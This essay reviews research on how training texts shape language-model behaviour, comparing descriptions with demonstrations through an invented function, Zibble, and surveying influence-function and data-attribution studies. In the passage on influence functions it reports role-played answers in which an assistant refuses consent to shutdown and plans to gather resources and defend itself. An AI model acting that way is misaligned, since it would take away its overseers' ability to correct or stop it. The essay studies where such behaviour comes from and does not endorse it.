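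The reply works, but it leaves open how closely a text must match the test. If a behaviour is writing one exact token after one exact prefix, a chat about Zibble of 4 does not demonstrate answering for 7, and hardly any training text demonstrates the behaviour in any test. *Simulators* points out that most prompts to which a model responds coherently never occur as prefixes in its training data. If the behaviour is instead "writing correctly about Zibble", the statement of the rule, the equation and the chat all demonstrate it. A researcher has to either choose a level of detail between these extremes before sorting texts, or measure how far each text is from the test instead of sorting them.

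The relation also fails to explain why some texts affect how a model does on a test that they don't demonstrate. Neither a cake recipe nor a statement of Zibble's rule demonstrates answering questions about Zibble, but the statement might help a model answer them, while nobody would expect the recipe to. To explain the difference, the thesis needs a theory of how learning to write one thing changes what a model writes elsewhere.

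### How a description can change an answer

One such theory treats training texts as evidence. An ideal Bayesian predictor assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world. For each new text, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the text's likelihood, the chance of finding that text if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that the predictor considers three rules for Zibble, 2x + 3, x + 7 and x² − 5, and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. It then reads "Zibble doubles its input and adds three". Let the likelihood of this sentence be 0.9 if the rule is 2x + 3, and 0.05 under each of the other rules, since writers sometimes make mistakes. (The chance of finding any exact sentence is far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) The probability of 2x + 3 becomes

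(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.05) = 0.9.

The equation "Zibble(4) = 11" doesn't help distinguish the three rules, because they all return 11 at 4 and the equation is equally likely under each. If equations are always correct, "Zibble(5) = 13" identifies the rule, because the other two return 12 and 20 at 5.

| Text read, starting from equal probabilities | 2x + 3 | x + 7 | x² − 5 |
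|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Zibble(4) = 11" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Zibble(5) = 13" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To answer what Zibble(7) is, the predictor adds up the probabilities of the rules that give each possible answer. Only 2x + 3 gives 17, so reading the description raises the probability of 17 from 0.33 to 0.9, even though the description contains no answers. Reading "Zibble(4) = 11", which is an instance of Zibble, leaves the probability of 17 at 0.33.

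For such a predictor, descriptions and demonstrations are both evidence and differ at most in strength. They can be equally strong. Suppose equations sometimes contain mistakes, so that "Zibble(5) = 13" has a likelihood of 0.9 under 2x + 3 and 0.05 under each of the other rules. The equation then changes the three probabilities exactly as the description did.

The description affects the answer only because the predictor treats articles about Zibble and replies to users as products of the same rule. If the sentence clearly came from a novel whose author had made up a different Zibble, it would be equally likely under all three rules and would change nothing. *Alignment Pretraining* finds that discussion of misaligned AI systems in pretraining data can make the final model less aligned, and the same reasoning could explain this. This material ranges from fiction to technical papers on AI safety.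 A safety paper does not recommend the misconduct it discusses, but a predictor could still use it as evidence of how AI systems behave. The fiction may also contain misconduct that a model could copy, so the finding doesn't show that such evidence is the cause.

### Why training is not Bayesian conditioning

Models do seem to infer things about authors, but this is weak support for a Bayesian account of training, because they inferred these things from text in their context. The network that Andreas trained inferred an author's type from earlier propositions in the same article, and the "Professor Smith" prompt came immediately before the questions. *Simulators* describes the aim of training as Bayes-optimal inference from a prompt, given the patterns in the training data. Using a description of Zibble from the training data requires out-of-context reasoning instead.

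Gradient descent has no step that compares the three rules with one another. A training step on the description improves the answer only if their gradients happen to align. An ideal predictor must revise its answers when it revises its beliefs about the rule, but the loss on the description is the same whether or not the answer changes.

In the extreme case, a program stores a separate list of probabilities for every prefix. It could learn to complete "Zibble doubles its input and adds" perfectly while its answer for Zibble of 7 stayed at chance. A neural network can avoid this because its predictions share parameters. But the chain rule and the loss are the same for both, so they cannot explain why only the network can transfer what it learns.

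Gradient descent also differs from an ideal predictor in how it responds to repetition and order. A second copy of a text, if recognized as a copy, gives an ideal predictor no new information, and the order of the texts doesn't change its conclusions. Gradient descent takes another step for every copy, and its result can depend on the order. In the chatbot experiments of Berglund and colleagues, paraphrases helped GPT-3 where copies did not. The paraphrases gave no new information about the chatbot's task, so an ideal predictor that correctly interpreted the original sentence would have gained little from them.

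Cook and colleagues also report that models follow instructions less reliably when the instructions appeared in training than when they are in the prompt. An ideal predictor might favour the prompt, because a rule placed just before a question is probably relevant to it. That reason is weak for an invented function with only one definition. More likely, training did not make the information in the instructions as usable as including it in the prompt does.

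The distinction between descriptions and demonstrations could therefore still exist as a difference in how a network learns from them. The description of Zibble and the error-prone equation "Zibble(5) = 13" provide equal evidence about the rule. If a network answered 17 for Zibble of 7 much more often after training on the equation than after training on the description, the evidence in the texts could not explain the difference. The difference might also vary between networks, or disappear as a network learned more. Cook and colleagues found that whether training on an instruction produces the behaviour depends on the rest of the training data.

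## The case that a text's role depends on what the model has already learned

If the rest of the training data affects whether an instruction works, two models could learn to predict "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" equally well, yet only one might answer 17 when a user asks for Zibble of 7. On this view, the sentence acts as an instruction only for that model. A researcher couldn't identify that model from the sentence or the loss, because the difference depends on what else each model has learned.

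### Rules and the ability to apply them

The idea that a rule is useless to someone who cannot apply it is much older than language models. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Carroll, 1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not accept that the two sides are therefore equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise grants it but still does not accept the conclusion, so Achilles has to add a premise about those three, and so on indefinitely.

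A developer could make the same mistake as Achilles. If a model has learned Zibble's rule but doesn't use it, the developer might add the sentence "When a user asks for Zibble of a number, apply Zibble's rule" to the training data. But this gives the model one more sentence to predict, and the model may not use that sentence either.

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) uses Carroll's puzzle to argue that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing facts. If acting intelligently always required thinking of a rule first, then thinking of the rule intelligently would require another rule, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Ryle concludes that "knowing a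 rule is knowing how". He adds that maxims help only the half-trained, so the same maxim can be useful to one player and useless to another.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's conclusion and argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Other philosophers strongly contested their account, including Noë (2005), who answered in *Against intellectualism* that they give no reason to take the proposal seriously. A theory of training doesn't have to settle this dispute, which is about what knowing how consists of. Even if a good player's skill is knowledge of some fact, both sides have to explain how the poor player learned the maxims without acquiring the skill.

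AI researchers had their own version of this dispute, which Terry Winograd discussed in a 1975 chapter, *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*. According to the blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), proceduralists believed that all human knowledge is procedural at root, while declarativists believed that it consists of statements of fact. Programmers also had a practical choice between building Zibble's arithmetic into the code that needed it and storing a statement of the rule, then writing separate programs to consult it. Many programs can share a stored statement, but it has no effect on the system's behavior unless a program consults it.

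### A model with two parameters

In a neural network, training has to produce the part that uses stored statements, because no programmer writes it. A toy model with two parameters shows how the same text could then have different effects. Let a measure how firmly the model has stored Zibble's rule, and let b measure how strongly it draws on stored rules when it answers questions. The model completes a statement of the rule correctly with probability σ(a), where the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. It answers a two-choice question about Zibble correctly with probability σ(ab).

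The loss on the description is −ln σ(a), which does not contain b, so training on the description changes only a. Suppose two models start at a = 0, one with b = 0 and the other with b = 1, and train on the description until a = 3. They go through identical updates and finish with the same loss, 0.05. The probability of answering the question correctly is now σ(3) = 0.95 for the model with b = 1, but still σ(0) = 0.5, or chance, for the model with b = 0.

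The approximation for small training steps, which multiplies the gradients of two texts, gives the same result. At a = 0, the product for the description and the question is b/4, which is zero for one model and positive for the other, although the texts are the same.

The model could also learn the description before it practises on other functions. If it starts with a = 3 and b = 0, and that practice raises b to 1, its accuracy on Zibble rises to 0.95 without further training on the description. Real networks have no single parameter like b. The toy model shows that the view is consistent with next-token training but does not establish that it is true.

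### Programming by Backprop

Cook and colleagues tested whether real models can acquire such an ability. They call their method Programming by Backprop, after backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient. They call the function that an instruction specifies its denotation. One of their made-up Python functions, Blaankle, doubles its input and returns the absolute value, so its denotation maps −7 to 14. Training on the declarative loss teaches a model to write the code for Blaankle. They then tested whether the model could compute Blaankle's denotation without having seen any examples of its outputs.

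The main experiment used 100 training functions and 100 test functions, built at random from arithmetic, conditions and loops. For each training function, the data included the source code and 30 examples of the function applied to an input. For the test functions, it included only the code. Cook and colleagues presented this data in two orders. In the proactive curriculum, a model trained first on the code and examples for the training functions, then on the code for the test functions. In the retroactive curriculum, it trained first on the code for all 200 functions, then on the examples for the training functions.

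The table shows the results of the proactive curriculum for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

| Stages completed | Text about the training functions | Text about the test functions | Accuracy on the test functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0% |
| Stage 1 only | Code and examples | None | Negligible to low |
| Stage 2 only | None | Code | Negligible to low |
| Both | Code and examples | Code | 37% |

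Stage 2 uses the same code and the same loss whether or not stage 1 comes first. Training on this code improved the model's answers only slightly without stage 1, but much more after it. The model scored low after stage 1 alone, so it was not simply guessing outputs from its practice with similar functions.

A less interesting explanation is that stage 1 only taught the model what an answer should look like. A model that has just trained on nothing but code might respond to a question with more code. In runs with Llama models, Cook and colleagues mixed 1,000 mathematics exercises into stage 2 to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, and found this crucial to success. But if stage 1 taught only the form of an answer, a modest number of functions should be enough. In these runs, accuracy on functions known only from code generally kept rising as the number of training functions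 grew to 800. A model with 1 billion parameters and 800 training functions did about as well as one with 8 billion parameters and 100 training functions.

The method also worked for text other than code. Cook and colleagues wrote artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that define which strings of words count as sentences. After either stage alone, a model's sentences obeyed a test grammar about as often as random strings of the grammar's words did. After both stages, they obeyed it far more often, even though the model wrote no reasoning first.

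Cook and colleagues also replaced the Python code with equivalent descriptions in English. Models learned less from the English than from the code, although the gap was smaller for larger models. The cause may be the text, if English is more ambiguous and wordy, or the model's history, if pretraining made models better at reasoning from code. The results do not show which explanation is right, but the wording alone cannot explain why the gap varies with model size.

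### Instructions that become usable later

The retroactive curriculum tests whether a model can start using code that it earlier learned only as text. It can, but its success depends on the kind of training used in the second stage. With supervised fine-tuning, the model at first memorised the examples for the training functions and needed more examples before it improved on the test functions. With reinforcement learning, it generalised sooner and more reliably. In a comparison on a Llama model, the results of preference training fell between the two.

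The toy model suggests a reason for the slow start. Supervised training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so the model can memorise the answers without using the stored code. Cook and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may do better because the model learns from answers it produced itself.

What a model learns after reading a text can therefore matter as much as what it learned before. A researcher who asks whether some code is an instruction for a model has to consider all the training up to the test, including any that came after the model saw the code.

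Cook and colleagues also tried mixing all the texts together in a single stage. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this worked less well than the proactive curriculum, but it came close when the code for each test function appeared many times under varied prompts. They think the early training steps on this code are probably wasted, because the model has not yet learned how code relates to outputs. But those steps may still be of some use, since in the retroactive curriculum a model is trained on all the code before any examples and can still learn to use it.

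Later practice does not always help. On problems from Leetcode, a website of programming exercises, the retroactive curriculum did about as well as training on the examples alone. The pretraining data probably included many similar programs, so the second stage had less to add.

### One instruction against 100 examples

After stage 1, training on a single instruction gave accuracy comparable to or better than training on up to 100 examples of the same function, whether the model wrote out its reasoning or answered directly. Both versions of the model had gone through stage 1, so the comparison does not put training on examples at a disadvantage. But it does not count the training that stage 1 itself required, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge.

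Stage 1 used 3,000 examples, 30 for each of 100 functions. If each later instruction replaces 100 examples, a developer has to teach about 30 new functions to save as many examples as stage 1 used. If each instruction replaces only 20 examples, the number rises to about 150. A developer who wants to teach a single function could use less data by skipping stage 1 and training on 100 examples of that function.

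An instruction can also correct a bias in a set of examples. Cook and colleagues invented several ciphers, including one called Alice that shifts each letter by a fixed number plus the letter's position in the message. With a shift of 3, and positions counted from zero, "cab" becomes "feg". When they trained GPT-4o on examples that favoured certain shifts, as web text favours a shift of 13, its accuracy varied with the shift. Accuracy varied less in a version trained first on Leetcode problems and then on the code for the ciphers. Combining the code with the skewed examples worked best.

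The cipher experiment also shows that preparatory training need not closely resemble the training that follows. Leetcode problems contain nothing about Alice, so the model must have learned something general from them about turning code into outputs. The examples still helped beyond what the code provided, and even the full curriculum worked less well than putting the instructions in the prompt.

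### Definitions from reliable and unreliable sources

Even statements that look almost the same can affect a model differently because of what it has already learned. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about these people. For instance, if xyz stood for Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

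The data also contained definitions, each consisting of one of two tags, an alias and a name. Definitions with one tag always gave the right name for the alias, and those with the other always gave a wrong one. Both tags were random six-character strings, so neither meant anything to the model beforehand.

In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. This time the definitions were correct under both tags. The model still answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage, even though its training loss was essentially the same for both sets of definitions. When definitions under each tag had been correct only half the time in the first stage, the tag made no difference to how well the model answered.

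Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. To look for the mechanism, they took a model that had completed only the first stage and computed gradients for new definitions and for questions about the same aliases. The two gradients pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. Under the small-step approximation, training on such a definition should therefore help more with the questions. The cause of this alignment is still unclear.

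The tag seems to make a difference while the model trains on the definition, and the model probably does not retrieve the tag when it answers. In the standard setup, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations during a question could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to treat the reliable tag as a sign of accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a tag's past reliability affects how much a model uses a definition, but a reliable tag may have no advantage over a new one. The effect was also small, and the data were artificial.

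### Definitions that a model can recite but not use

Some models learn a definition and practise applying similar ones, but still cannot apply it. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with models trained from scratch. The title comes from experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to them when researchers put them back hungry or thirsty. They had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

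One test used 4,096 invented codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Each training document contained a codebook's definition, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codebooks, Lampinen and colleagues left certain pairs of symbols out of every encoded message, so these pairs appeared only in definitions.

After training, the model could recite the definitions. It could also encode messages using the left-out pairs if the definition was in the prompt, but without the definition its accuracy was close to zero. Ryle called this kind of knowledge "museum-possession". His example is a person who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley.

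This result is awkward for the view that preparation turns descriptions into instructions. The model had encoded many messages with codebooks whose definitions it had also learned, which looks much like stage 1 of the proactive curriculum. The model may have failed because it never needed the definitions. A codebook has only 40 pairs, so the model could learn every pair it had to use from the encoded messages. Cook and colleagues gave only 30 examples for each training function, so knowing the code could still help with other inputs. Their models were also pretrained, whereas the codebook model was trained from scratch.

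Lampinen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. Models may pass tests like the one with the Pangolin chatbot by association, because training has linked "Pangolin" with "German". When they removed such associations from one of their own tests, on facts about categories, accuracy fell. Association could well explain why a model replies in German, but it explains less convincingly how a model correctly computes an unfamiliar function for a particular number.

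They fixed the failure by putting the relevant training document back in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model could then encode messages with the left-out pairs. But this worked well only if some training documents had contained both a definition and a message. Without such documents, accuracy on the left-out pairs was about 6%. So a model also has to learn to use a definition from the prompt.

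### Whether the view classifies texts by their results

A critic could object that this view classifies texts by how the model responds to them in the test. If a text counts as an instruction for a model only when the model follows it, then "models follow instructions" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it.

Any version of the contrast can be defined circularly, but researchers can avoid this here by specifying before the test which training history a model needs. The claim then becomes a prediction, which can be wrong, that a model with that history will act on a text and a model without it will not. Cook and colleagues could have found that stage 2 worked equally well with and without stage 1, which would have counted against the view. The codebook model had a history that seemed sufficient, but it failed.

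This view doesn't yet predict a text's role very well before the model trains on it. "Has practised applying definitions" describes both the codebook model and Qwen3-14B after stage 1, but only one of them could use a new definition. One remedy is to measure the ability on other texts. A researcher could teach a model 50 functions from code alone, check how many it can execute, and use the score to predict how it will do on 50 more. Another is to measure how well the gradients for a text align with those for the test questions before the model trains on the text, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did.

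Defenders of the distinction between descriptions and demonstrations can accept all these findings. The code for Blaankle still specifies a function when a model cannot execute it, and Cook and colleagues had to separate instructions from examples by content before they could build either curriculum. The view that a text's role depends on prior learning therefore does not replace the distinction, but it undermines general claims about how well descriptions work, because the same description can succeed or fail depending on the model's other training.

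The same applies to demonstrations. A model that has learned no arithmetic could memorise "Zibble(4) = 11" and "Zibble(5) = 13" without getting any closer to working out Zibble(7). When Cook and colleagues compared one instruction with 100 examples, the model went through stage 1 in both cases, so the experiment does not show how well the examples would have worked without it.

The two roles also leave out intermediate cases. With the full curriculum, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the test functions was 37%, so their code worked as an instruction only some of the time. Sorting such texts by role would require a cut-off, and the same code could fall on the other side of it for a model with more parameters or more training.

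## The case for measuring distance instead of sorting texts into two kinds

Researchers do not need a cut-off if they measure how far a training text is from the test behaviour and report the distance as a number. For "Zibble(4) = 11", they would measure how close the text is to a question about Zibble(5), compared with other texts, without having to classify it as a description or a demonstration.

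*From Style to Facts* applies this approach to a similar distinction, between customising how a model performs a task and teaching it facts. The paper calls this "a distinction without a difference", although the conventional view is that fine-tuning works well for the first and poorly for the second. It describes experiments that trained Gemini 1.5 models on a range of datasets built to fall between the cases where fine-tuning succeeds and those where it fails. Specific factors, such as the format of the training data, explained the results. Models generalised much better from facts in question-and-answer form than from facts in articles.

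To treat descriptions and demonstrations in the same way, researchers need a definition of distance. There are at least five candidates.

### Five measures

The simplest measure counts shared word sequences. For two-word sequences, the score is the fraction of word pairs in the test prompt that also occur in the training text. The test prompt "What is Zibble of 5?" has four pairs, and the training text "What is Zibble of 4?" contains three of them, so the score is 3/4. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words found in either. BM25, a formula used in search engines, also ignores order but gives more weight to rare words.

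Embeddings compare meaning as well as wording. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. For two lists u and v, a common definition of distance is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when u and v point in the same direction.

The third measure, code length saved, requires a model to read the training text in its prompt:

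log p(answer | prompt, text) − log p(answer | prompt)

"Code" here means a way of encoding messages, not programming. Two people who share a model can encode an answer in a message of length −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so a more probable answer needs a shorter message. The formula gives the amount by which the text shortens the message, and a text that shortens it more counts as nearer. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser version, the share of test answers that become more probable when the prompt includes the text.

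Gradient similarity is ∇L(text) · ∇L(answer), the product that approximates the effect of a small training step, with only the answer's tokens scored in the second loss. Influence functions refine this by estimating how the answer's probability would change if the training data had contained one more copy of the text:

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(text)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how fast the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move. Its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

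The last measure is the number of inference steps between the text and the answer. It needs no model, but someone has to decide what counts as a step.

### The Zibble texts ranked

Suppose the test prompt is "What is Zibble of 5?" and its answer is 13. The training chat consists of "What is Zibble of 4?" and the reply "11". The table ranks the five Zibble texts from nearest (1) to farthest (5), with an equals sign for ties. The rankings for embeddings and gradients are guesses, and the one for code length is based on made-up probabilities.

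| Measure | (a) Statement of the rule | (b) Source code | (c) Equation | (d) Chat | (e) Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word pairs | 3= | 3= | 3= | 1 | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Embedding distance (guess) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Code length saved (illustrative) | 1= | 1= | 4= | 4= | 1= |
| Gradient similarity, model with no practice in applying rules (guess) | 4= | 4= | 2 | 1 | 3 |
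| Gradient similarity, model with such practice (guess) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Inference steps | 1= | 1= | 4= | 4= | 3 |

The two word-matching measures rank the worked example differently. It ranks second on word pairs because it contains the pair "Zibble of". But its length lowers its Jaccard similarity to 2/23 (0.087), just below the plain statement's 1/11 (0.091) and far below the chat's 4/7 (0.571).

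For code length, suppose a model gives 13 a probability of 0.02 with no text in the prompt, 0.9 when the prompt states the rule, and 0.1 when the prompt includes only the example that Zibble of 4 is 11. Stating the rule shortens the code for 13 by ln 45 = 3.81 nats, and giving the example shortens it by ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

Getting from the statement or the source code to the answer takes two inference steps, doubling 5 and adding three. The worked example requires a third, because a reader has to assume that three is added for 5 as it was for 4. The answer, 13, can't be deduced from the equation or the chat, because the rule x + 7 fits both and gives 12 for 5.

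The chat is therefore nearest to the prompt by wording but among the farthest by inference steps. The source code shares only one word with the prompt but is among the nearest by inference steps. Wording favours the demonstration and content favours the descriptions, so the measures divide the texts much as the two categories did. A researcher who picks one measure has already decided whether wording or content matters.

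Unlike ordinary distance, two of the measures also depend on direction. The statement of Zibble's rule makes it almost certain that Zibble of 5 is 13, but that one example fits many rules.

### Influence functions in large models

Influence functions can put every document in a corpus on one scale without anyone sorting the documents first. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For each answer they studied, they searched millions of training passages for the ones that most increased the answer's probability.

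Larger models seem to depend more on related content and less on shared words, so no fixed measure of wording would suit both small and large models. One query was a word problem about how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. For the smallest model, a highly influential passage came from a legal dispute about the clips on a lift. For the largest, the top passages were solutions to other math problems, one in trigonometry and one about the average number of friends in a group. Another query was a binary search program with single-letter variable names. The smallest model's most influential passage repeated those letters, while one of the most influential passages for the largest model was a binary search in Java.

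In some of the answers, the assistant played a misaligned AI. In one, it refused to consent to being shut down, and the most influential passage for the largest model was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay. In two others, it planned to gather resources and defend itself, and the top passages were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. The scene shows an AI acting, while the articles mostly describe how one might act. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-play came from both examples and descriptions. These results favour the graded view, since both kinds of text were near the behaviour when distance was measured by influence.

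Grosse and colleagues also found that influence depended heavily on word order. They tested sentences saying that Zorald Pfaff was the first president of an invented country, using a prompt that mentioned the office and left the model to supply the name. Sentences that put the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. Influence fell when the name came first, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference, so only the name had helped. Both orders state the same fact in nearly the same words, so neither Jaccard similarity nor a count of inference steps would distinguish them. By analogy, "11 = Zibble(4)" might be much farther from the test than "Zibble(4) = 11".

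Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare reasoning with factual recall. They gave each of their two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. Documents that strongly influenced one slope question usually also strongly influenced others with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

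By contrast, a document that contained part of the answer often had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that gave the result of an intermediate step but were not among the 500 most influential. Code did not always help either. It was overrepresented among the documents that raised the probability of the mathematical answers, but also among those that lowered it.

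Documents that give the slope formula (descriptions) and documents that solve a slope problem (demonstrations) both ranked high, so sorting them into two kinds would have hidden what they have in common. But the search covered only a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens, and the most influential documents for reasoning may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

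### How far the effects of training spread

Researchers can also keep the training text fixed and test the model on questions less closely related to it. Slocum and colleagues count how far an implanted fact influences a model's other answers as one part of how deeply the model believes it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes models trained on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. Their answers changed most on direct political questions and less as semantic distance increased, though the training still affected results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

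In the paper's second experiment, training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' attitudes on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones or in other tasks. This could mean that conversations have more effect than documents at the same distance, in which case distance alone would not explain the results. But the two experiments also differed in topic and in whether they taught preferences or facts, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for any one explanation.

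Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, measured unwanted spread. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and trained other models on one text at a time. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Their priming score averages the following ratio over a set of unrelated prompts:

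p(keyword | prompt) after training / p(keyword | prompt) before training

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 (invented figures), the ratio for that prompt would be 100.

The best predictor of the score was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its original text before training. The keyword spread to other prompts when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and spread little when it was higher. This held for three families of models. Distance also mattered, since a text about a colour had much less effect on prompts about countries or jobs. But two texts about vermilion could be equally far from a question about sand and differ greatly in their effect, because the model assigned the keyword a lower probability in one of them. A measure of distance would need a second number to account for this probability.

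How far an effect spreads also depends on the model. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. After training on a false fact, the smaller model changed related beliefs as expected, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always change the related ones much.

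### Disagreements between the measures

The measures also disagree on real data, so the shortness of the Zibble texts may not be the only reason their rankings conflict. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 measures from four families, based on word overlap, embeddings, gradients and the model's internal states. They tested whether scores from one measure could predict which of two training documents another measure would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both measures came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. They conclude that fully describing a document's influence may require combining measures.

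This supports the objection that a single number hides several dimensions. Researchers could report several distances for each text, but then they often could not say which of two texts is nearer. Even texts at the same distance can teach different things. One model might know Zibble's rule but often fail to apply it, while another might have learned a wrong rule from a few equations. Both could answer the same share of questions correctly, but the first would need practice and the second would need more equations.

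Two of the measures disagree in a way that matters for descriptions in documents. Jiao and colleagues compared code length saved with gradient similarity, using instructions and responses as the test. When the training texts were also instructions with responses, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.73 for one model and 0.54 for another. When the training texts were passages of ordinary pretraining data, it was only 0.07 and 0.12. Gradient similarity still tracked the effect of a training step on those passages fairly well, with correlations of about 0.64. The mismatch therefore comes from the difference between reading a text in a prompt and training on it. Zibble's rule does best on code length saved, but that measure may be a poor guide to the effect of training on the rule.

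Gradient measures are not fully reliable either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of deleting training examples or giving them more weight. However, when Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

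Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They removed every sentence they could find with a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and trained a second model without those sentences. For test items that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest. With the best approximation, the removed sentences made up 86% of the top ten for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than influence functions on facts.

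Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a word-matching method, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. BM25 at least takes little compute, and it is a useful control for whether shared keywords explain a result.

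### Near texts and effective texts

Even if researchers agreed on a measure, the nearest text might not be the best one to train on. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the entire training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion tokens, and tested how well different methods found useful passages for several thousand facts. BM25 was best at finding passages that stated the fact, but a gradient method called TrackStar was best at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it.

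Chang and colleagues measured this effect by training the finished model for one step on a passage and recording the change in the answer's probability. Many of the passages that raised the probability did not contain the fact and only reinforced the model's existing predictions about common names or types of relation. Because the test came at the end of training, it may understate the value of passages the model had already learned from. The gap between passages that state a fact and passages that make the model produce it also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer.

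Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, presented the same problems as prose, graph data and Python code. Each problem asked for the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, some of which could run in parallel. Training on graphs or code alone did not reliably help with prose, although the same procedure solves all three. Counting inference steps would not capture the difference between these forms.

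Yet adding the more distant material could help. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78% of the prose problems in the test after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on prose. It solved 70% after 80 steps on prose alone, and only 43% with prose first and graphs second, so order mattered as well as distance. With supervised fine-tuning, the switch from graphs to prose made almost no difference (25% against 24%), so the result may not apply to texts that a model only learns to predict. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that a small dataset of advice worked as well as a larger one that was closer to the test.

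A defender of the graded view could reply that such cases only show that researchers used the wrong distance, and that a proper measure would place the graph problems nearer. But if researchers adjust the measure until the most effective text is always nearest, the claim that nearer texts work better becomes true by definition.

### Measures computed from the model

Gradient similarity nearly has this problem. Suppose a researcher says that training on Zibble's rule made a model answer 13 because the gradients for the rule and the answer were similar. Gradient similarity estimates how much training on the rule will raise the probability of the answer, so this explanation mostly restates the result. It can still be a useful prediction, since a researcher can compute it before training and test it afterwards. The keyword probabilities that Sun and colleagues used are less open to the objection,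 because they come from the training text and don't involve the test prompts.

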